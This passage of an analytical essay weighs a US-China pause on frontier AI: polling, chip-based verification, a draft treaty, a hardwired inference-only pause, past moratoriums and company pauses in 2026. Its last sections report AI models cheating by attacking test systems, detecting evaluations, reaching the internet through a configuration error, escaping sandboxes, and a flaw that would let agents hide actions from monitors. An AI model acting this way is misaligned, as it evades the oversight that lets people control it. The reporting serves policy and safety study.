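The agreements also depend heavily on the two men who made them. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a pause might have to last much longer.

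### What American voters want

In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

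These priorities suggest that many voters' preferences are closer to those of players in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, since they worry more about losing control of AI than about losing to China. But the poll results don't distinguish people who would support a slowdown only if China joined from people who would support one regardless.

Fear of extinction is also far from universal. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but only 33% (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans) saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. More people worried about hacking (73%) and lost jobs (65%), according to The Pulse of NH. Regulation or better defences could reduce both dangers without a pause.

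Much of the anger in the midterm elections was about data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio used that anger to defeat Republican incumbents, though the national mood also strongly favoured the party. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Someone can vote for a restriction because of noise or electricity bills without ever having thought about superintelligence.

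Campaign spending on AI policy had mixed results. Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that many of these candidates were in safe seats, so the higher success rate is weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Leading the Future's network also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

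The new Congress could slow American companies more easily than it could bring about a joint stop. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, would need four Republicans to pass one and more to override a veto. The president would have to negotiate any treaty with China before the Senate could approve it, which would take two-thirds of the senators voting. If Trump keeps refusing, the earliest opportunity may come after the 2028 election, and a later president could abandon the treaty.

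## Enforcing a stop, and what enforcement costs

If the United States and China agreed to stop, each would want proof that the other had done so. Inspectors can find and count chips, though they can't see what researchers are thinking. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that people can stop AI by targeting chips, and the most detailed plans take this approach.

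### Why the plans start with chips

A law could ban companies from training larger models. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* points out that officials would then rely on companies' own declarations, and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. This is a fair criticism of a law that ignores hardware, because from the outside a training run looks much like any other computation.

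Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). Only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction, calls it simple to stop making new AI chips. That is probably right, but companies have already sold millions of AI chips.

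Large groups of chips are hard to hide because of the buildings and power they need. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 top-end chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has and how fast they run can also calculate the largest model the site could train in a year.

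### The draft agreement, step by step

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Before a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, the developer has to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Further training of existing models is limited to 10²³ operations, because nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have downloaded. A technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology or driverless cars.

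The limits are set low partly to slow down anyone who violates them. *AI breakout time* argues that strong permitted models would leave a violator with less to do and would also speed up the violator's research.

Next, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it at a declared site. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unregistered cluster could break the upper limit only very slowly. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop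 making chips.

Inspectors at the declared sites would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see if it gave the same results. If they couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

This last power is limited because each inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

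The draft would ban research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across distant sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. A secret project that hired 100 of the most important people would be hard to hide, but officials might not notice one with five people and a new idea.

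A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Other members could then impose sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never signed. The attacking member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Deterrence may require such a threat, but the threat also means that a mistaken intelligence report could start a war.

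### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. People could then keep using existing models for perhaps ten years while nobody trained stronger ones.

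Training requires operations that inference does not, such as working out how each parameter contributed to an error. Designers can therefore build a chip that is fast at inference but impractical for training. They can even build an approved model's parameters into the circuits, so that nobody can change them. Mint notes that chips with built-in models already exist, but that few customers want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A pause would remove that problem. However, building in a model also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a company that found a dangerous flaw might have to replace the chips.

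Owners would have to retire their old chips as factories produced more of the new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace existing hardware. In its first years, the hardwired pause would therefore need much of the same registration and inspection as the MIRI researchers' agreement.

One way to control the old chips is to slow the connections between them. In training, chips constantly exchange updates to the parameters, while in inference a rack of chips mostly receives and sends text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, or attaching simple devices that check that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second. A full update of a model with a trillion parameters is about 2 terabytes,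 at two bytes per parameter. The existing cables could send it in five seconds, but at 100 kilobytes a second it would take about 230 days.

Inference needs far less bandwidth. According to the same proposal, Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That comes to about 6,000 tokens a second for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 kilobytes of text a second, so customers might hardly notice the limit.

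But researchers are learning to train with slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. That is only a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model, but it shows that the limits would have to tighten as methods improved. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out that training across several sites still requires enough chips in total.

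### What better methods do to a limit

A limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a figure of three for the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. At that rate, after three years the same cluster can do what originally took one 27 (3³) times larger. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly factor ranging from three to 60.

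Fithian says GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. The table shows how soon a smaller number of the same chips could repeat the training in the same time. The middle row is an assumed value between the two estimates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Work of a fixed cluster after 3 years | 100,000 chips become 1,000 | 100,000 become 100 | 100,000 become 16 |
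|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 2 years | 3 years | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 216,000 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

If inspectors start to have trouble detecting projects somewhere between 1,000 and 100 chips, they could miss an Astra-sized project after four to six years in the first row and in less than two years in the last. The MIRI researchers' cap of 10²⁴ operations would weaken at the same rates, allowing models as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models after 4.2 years at the lowest rate and 1.1 years at the highest.

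The pause is meant to prevent models stronger than Astra. Training another model like Astra would not add a new danger, because Astra already exists and people could go on using it. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times as much compute as Astra, or 10 million chips for the same few months. That requirement would fall to 1,000 chips after about 8.4 years at the threefold rate, four years at the tenfold rate and a little over two at the highest. A ten-year pause is therefore nearly plausible at the threefold rate, but not if the higher estimates are right. Mint concedes that the length of the pause depends on the pace of these gains.

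A stop would probably slow the gains too, because researchers often need large experiments to test new methods. If a research ban cut yearly progress from threefold to 1.2-fold, ten years of progress would let one chip do the work of about six, instead of 59,000. In a long stop, the ban on research would therefore matter even more than the limit on training. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that monitoring chips can't rule out progress in secret data centres. Officials could scan requests to existing models for help with banned research, but they would need to monitor virtually every relevant cluster.

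A single discovery could also shorten the schedule, perhaps without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the threefold rate, another such discovery would bring each date forward by about 1.8 years.

*Is a pause enforceable* asks whether every policy has a breakdown point, a training run so small that governments can no longer regulate it. Chip controls, at least, may not have one. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that people can obtain chips outside an agreement more easily when they need fewer of them, but that no particular number makes the controls collapse. Governments would more likely lose confidence gradually than face a clear deadline.

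### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (June 2026), Peter Barnett, who also helped draft the MIRI researchers' agreement, asks which developments would prevent governments from stopping AI later, and whether anyone could reverse those developments. He doesn't call on governments to stop AI now.

He considers some of the obstacles reversible. Leaders can change their minds about inspections, and companies can lose political influence. It would be difficult to recover chips that smugglers had spread around the world, or to wean a dependent society off AI. It would be almost impossible to make researchers unlearn a better training method or to take back a dangerous model after its release.

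A dangerous model would make a stop harder to enforce even if it were never released, because a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so someone could carry them out of a building on a portable drive. Even if a company deleted its dangerous model, it might be unable to prove to other countries that no copy remained. Governments would then have to monitor far smaller groups of chips, for inference as well as training. Peter Barnett therefore wants any stop to begin before such a model exists.

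He concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are. This uncertainty supports acting early, but it could also support acting at almost any time, since an official could never show that the danger point was still years away. His recommendations don't depend on resolving it, because they cost relatively little today. Governments could require new chips to report their location, discourage sales to small buyers who could rent computing power instead, and pay for research into monitoring. These measures would help governments control chip smuggling even if they never stopped AI.

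Some lighter measures could slow companies immediately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable, and having auditors check how the compute is used. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough, and would use the year to prepare a stronger regime. Because their plan needs auditors at only a few companies, it could start much sooner than one that needs a worldwide search for chips.

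### A single chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a policy relying on a single chokepoint is brittle, because once somebody gets around it, nothing else protects the public. A society with many separate defences can lose one and still have the rest.

Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, replies in Nautilus that verification should start from how large a violation would have to be. He says a violator who wanted to move beyond Astra would need an enormous number of chips for months. The Mint article says the violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else. A few hidden chips would therefore hardly matter, and companies also leave records when they buy chips and deduct the cost from their taxes.

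They also describe several chokepoints. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss, and shipping one of its most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has tried harder than any other country to carry out every step of chipmaking itself. According to Fithian, it can build the second-best kind of chip-printing machine but still needs components from abroad. A country that got around one supplier would soon need another.

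This is a good answer for the next few years. It gets weaker as the number of chips needed falls, because supplier monopolies offer no protection against someone who can use existing chips. How long it holds therefore depends on the pace of research, which neither side can predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism would be decisive if governments relied on the chokepoint forever, but it is much less damaging if they use the time to build the other defences, which would still be in place if the chokepoint failed.

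### The bill for the economy

In September, after AI executives called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6% in a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that a pause would not materially slow AI companies' growth, because they could keep selling their current models. That may be true of a short pause, but a hardwired pause would also end production of the chips Nvidia's business depends on, though whoever made the replacements would earn money from them.

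### Whether progress would come back all at once

Many critics of a pause worry about an overhang. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in a 2023 debate, thought lifting one could lead to a faster and more dangerous jump in capabilities. Suppose governments banned large training runs for three years but did nothing else. If training methods improved threefold a year and the number of chips doubled each year, the first run after the ban could be worth 27 × 8, or 216, times as much as the last run before it. AI would be no more capable than without the ban, but people would have less chance to learn from the steps in between.

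In a small pause already under way, Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued and that Amodei expects it to make up some but not all of the delay.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked through the history of other technologies for overhangs, in which progress leaps forward after an interruption, and found none. One might expect the same of AI. But a reader of the study objected that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper because of demand from other customers. This seems a strong objection to a ban that covers only training.

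It applies less to the two detailed plans. The hardwired pause would stop the growth in training chips and retire the old ones, so the factor of eight would disappear. The MIRI researchers' agreement would restrict research and allow limits on yearly chip production. Governments could also end the stop by raising the training limit in small steps, if developers obeyed each one.

### Research in secret, and research on weaker models

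A stop in one country could send researchers and investment to another. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want sanctions and export controls on countries that stay out.

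Secret research could be more dangerous than open research. A hidden laboratory can't publish its safety problems, invite auditors or hire freely, and it has to hurry before somebody finds it. But it would also have few people and chips, which would slow its work. Whether a stop lowers the total risk depends on how much slower hidden research is than open research, and judging from the table, that gap seems to shrink each year.

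Belrose also feared that a pause would hurt alignment research. She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general AI systems to study and produced theories that were mostly useless or misleading, and that a pause would bring back such a period. Amodei said much the same about 2023, and Carlsmith expects most learning to come from working with real systems.

The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Under either plan, researchers could spend years studying models as strong as Astra, which already break into servers and detect when someone is testing them. Anthropic is using its own delay to move dozens of engineers from improving models to making them safer, with more than 100 others to follow. Still, some problems may appear only in stronger models. Researchers also need to retrain models to test many of their ideas, which they could not do if a hardwired pause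 left them with inference-only chips. Mint suggests internationally governed preserves, where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared research.

### Who gains power

A stop protects the companies that are ahead when it begins. Nobody could train a better model to compete with them, and the hardwired pause proposal admits that they could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. An investment analyst told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation to prevent competition. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that would be easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Price controls or a duty to license models to competitors could limit the damage, though both would give regulators more work.

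In 2023 Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a worldwide pause succeeded, because she thought such a pause would very likely need a global government. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%. On those numbers, a successful pause would create a much larger risk than the one it averted. Someone who put the risk from AI at 20% and the risk of tyranny at 5% would conclude the opposite.

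Much of this disagreement is about what enforcement requires. Countries have accepted inspections of their nuclear plants under treaties, without forming a world government. The MIRI researchers' proposed agreement is closer to those treaties than to a world government, since members would keep their own governments and armies. But it would give two countries control over everyone's access to AI chips, let officials monitor researchers, and permit attacks on countries that had not agreed to it. This would seriously concentrate power, though it would fall well short of tyranny.

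Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who would see this as accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent a speculative one. Courts, published rules and narrow powers would make enforcement less dangerous, but they would also make it easier for violators to delay inspections.

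### Polarisation, and a pause that never ends

Americans are not yet divided by party over the speed of AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) points out that in the October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, a majority in every party held that view. Enforcement could change that. Voters who like the idea of a slowdown may feel differently once officials interview scientists or a chip factory closes, and Trump already describes opposition to AI as a "SICK conspiracy". If one party became associated with the policy, the other could end it after the next election. A pause that started too early and seemed to achieve nothing might also make it harder to win support for a later one, which is one way the badly run pause Bostrom fears could do harm.

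Matthew Barnett (not the author of *The Closing Window*), who took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, feared that a pause might last too long. He observed that governments tend either to lift a moratorium quickly or to make it an indefinite ban. He thought an indefinite AI pause would be much worse than a short one and probably worse than none.

In the earlier example, the risk from a launch starts at 20% and halves every five years. If 0.75% of people die each year, a launch after ten years gives each person an 88% chance of living to see a safe superintelligence, compared with 80% for a launch today. That advantage disappears if the pause has more than about a 9% chance of becoming permanent. The calculation exaggerates the loss from a permanent pause, because people would still live ordinary lives and could keep using the AI they had. Even so, people who want a long pause also need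 a credible way to end it.

The hardwired pause would be slow to end, because factories would have to start making training-capable chips again. Countries would therefore have time to notice if another country prepared to break the agreement. But if researchers solved alignment in the fourth year, everyone might have to wait several more years to use the solution.

Belrose argued that a worldwide pause would probably fail and that it would be dangerous if it succeeded. The two claims are consistent, but measures that keep a pause from failing can also make it more dangerous. If training keeps getting cheaper, governments could make a pause permanent only by monitoring ever smaller computers, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. A government that refused to monitor them would eventually have to let the pause end, whether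 or not anyone had solved alignment.

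## What earlier stops achieved

The history of moratoriums is more varied than Matthew Barnett's claim that governments either lift them quickly or turn them into indefinite bans. Biologists stopped some genetic experiments in 1974 and had ordinary rules two years later. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, started again in 1961 and signed a treaty in 1963. The United States stopped funding some research on dangerous viruses in 2014, replaced the stop with a review panel in 2017, and ordered a new stop in 2025. Much depended on who had to obey, whether outsiders could see a breach, and what had to happen before work could resume.

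### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and he postponed the experiment after other scientists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

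The letter had no legal force, but there is no record of anyone defying it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. A scientist who cheated would also have gained little, because researchers get credit for results by publishing them, which would have exposed the breach.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should come next. They agreed to match the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. The full pause had lasted seven months, and the rules came 23 months after the letter. NIH loosened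 them as years passed without an accident, and in 1982 insulin made by recombinant bacteria went on sale.

The pause in recombinant DNA research could end quickly because biologists knew what containment required and could build it. It also came before anyone could make much money from the work. Once they could, the new rules came under strain almost immediately. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The group later destroyed the results.

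### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They signed nothing, and each relied mainly on its own ability to detect the others' explosions. Instruments could pick up a large explosion in the air from thousands of kilometres away, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake.

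At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion people have ever produced. Such a series takes more than a few days to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

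A ban on training could fail in the same way. A laboratory barred from training could still assemble its chips, data and code, then start an enormous run as soon as the ban ended or the laboratory chose to break it.

Despite the collapse, the three countries agreed in a 1963 treaty to end tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could all detect from outside. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests. Negotiations over AI might similarly produce a ban on the largest training runs but no agreement on research into better methods.

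### Dangerous viruses and edited embryos

Some virologists make a virus more infectious or deadly, usually to learn whether it could become so in nature. People often call this gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such experiments on the flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The stop affected about 20 projects at first, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

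Officials had spent the three years working out how to decide about the experiments, a much easier condition to meet than proving them safe, which nobody had done. But the rule required officials to predict results, since it covered only work they could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous. In 2016 NIH decided that this did not describe the bat coronavirus experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American nonprofit, a decision critics still dispute. Officials who had to predict whether a training run would produce a dangerous model would face the same difficulty, probably in a worse form.

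The funding pause also did not apply to privately funded or foreign laboratories. The review panel evidently had not settled the argument, since President Trump ordered another stop in May 2025.

Scientists have tried to stop anyone from creating babies from edited human embryos. A change to an embryo's DNA can pass to all of the resulting person's descendants. In December 2015 an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory. Many countries already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty that China has not joined, forbids attempts to change the genome of a person's descendants.

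In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to protect them from HIV. Some scientists abroad had known of his plans but did not report him publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other scientist has announced such a birth since, so his breach did not start a rush. This restraint may be harder to maintain now that investors are interested. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be done safely.

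Whether one breach in several years counts as success depends on how much harm one breach can do. He Jiankui's embryo editing endangered three children, twins and a third child born later. A single breach of a ban on superintelligence might endanger everyone, so a record that looks good for embryo editing would be nowhere near good enough.

### Encryption

The United States used to treat exports of strong encryption software as weapons exports. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one using borrowed computers. The 128-bit keys that companies sold in the United States have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

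Officials had little chance of enforcing the limits on exporting encryption software, because anyone with the software could copy it. When the government investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, he had the code printed as a book, which the export rules did not cover, so people abroad only had to scan it. By 1999 researchers had counted about 800 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies were losing sales and courts had begun to treat code as speech. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

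The weak products did damage for much longer. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to treat this as a warning, particularly for rules on open-weight models, which people can also copy. It is a poorer guide to rules on training, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, while a program like PGP needed only a home computer.

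### Technologies nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies technological restraint, thinks people are too pessimistic about whether a technology can be stopped because they tend to think of the ones that exist. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which were meant to scatter radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty failed.

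Maas estimates that countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten countries are generally thought to have built a bomb, so about 70% of the programmes ended without one.

Maas also warns against assuming that abandoned technologies could never have worked. That is a fair correction, but sometimes the assumption is right. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft partly because they were expensive and hard to make safe, so that case is little evidence of whether a company would give up a product that millions of people pay for. Maas doesn't claim that his list shows restraint on AI would be easy or wise. He finds that people give up a technology more readily when the benefits are distant and uncertain, the intermediate steps make no money, a single institution is in charge, or the public dislikes it. When he wrote in 2022, he thought AI mostly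 lacked these features, though public dislike of it has grown since then.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies wrote their own rules for stopping before any government did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorts models by danger and sets safeguards for each level. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that a model at the second level may describe how to make a biological weapon, but no better than an internet search would. A model at the third level could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If Anthropic did not have the safeguards for that level ready, it would have to weaken the model or postpone its release.

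The policy had an early test in February 2025. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the launch, although he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, which suggests that a longer delay would have been even more so.

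A year later Anthropic withdrew the strongest part of the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the old rule would have required the company to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to being tied to the mast. But Odysseus had his sailors tie him there because he expected to change his mind, and a promise to pause is useful for the same reason. The new policy still calls for delay when Anthropic has a significant lead, which is what Carlsmith means by burning a lead.

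Anthropic still showed some restraint when it dropped its pledge. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later said that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This delay, the company's longest known, began in the month it dropped the pledge. Whether a company has a written pledge seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will hold back.

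OpenAI still promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot safeguard. Like Anthropic, it decides for itself whether it can safeguard a system.

### The stops of 2026

The main stops that followed applied to pretraining, releases, and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes.

| Stop | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What a rival did meanwhile |
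|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra was a dangerous hacker | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Anthropic said it did not need to pause |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
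| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | A successor came out in November | The release of one model | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a wish for better security and alignment | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next flagship model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

OpenAI had made a smaller stop before these. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group of staff were using internally. The staff saw kinds of failure that the tests had missed, so the company suspended access and wrote new tests.

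OpenAI's clearest improvement during the summer pause was to its monitoring. Until then, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now monitors all such runs for its stronger models, and that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

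The evidence of better alignment is less convincing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests in which a model faces a very hard task and can cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra can often detect when it is being tested, and it carried out unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run.

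Less than three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped again and had teams of its own agents try to break out of its training and testing environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents discovered unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Biologists also used their pause after 1974 to build better containment, although the bacteria they worked with did not search for flaws in it as AI agents can.

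The September pause probably disrupted OpenAI's research a lot for its length, because it covered internal use as well as training. Rodriguez cites OpenAI's estimate that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If all of those agents ran on the models it switched off, the company lost about three-quarters of its research labour for 11 days. The pause affected its sales much less. OpenAI lists releases of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the pause.

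Outsiders learned most of this late. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and the research group Redwood published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

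Cancelling one release can change little, as OpenAI's shelved model shows. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. The model also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of agents, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters before the release, so the delay may have made the product safer, but it hardly slowed the increase in capability.

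### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay in November is unusual because nothing had gone wrong. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has since repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers to make their parameters harder to steal (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continues.

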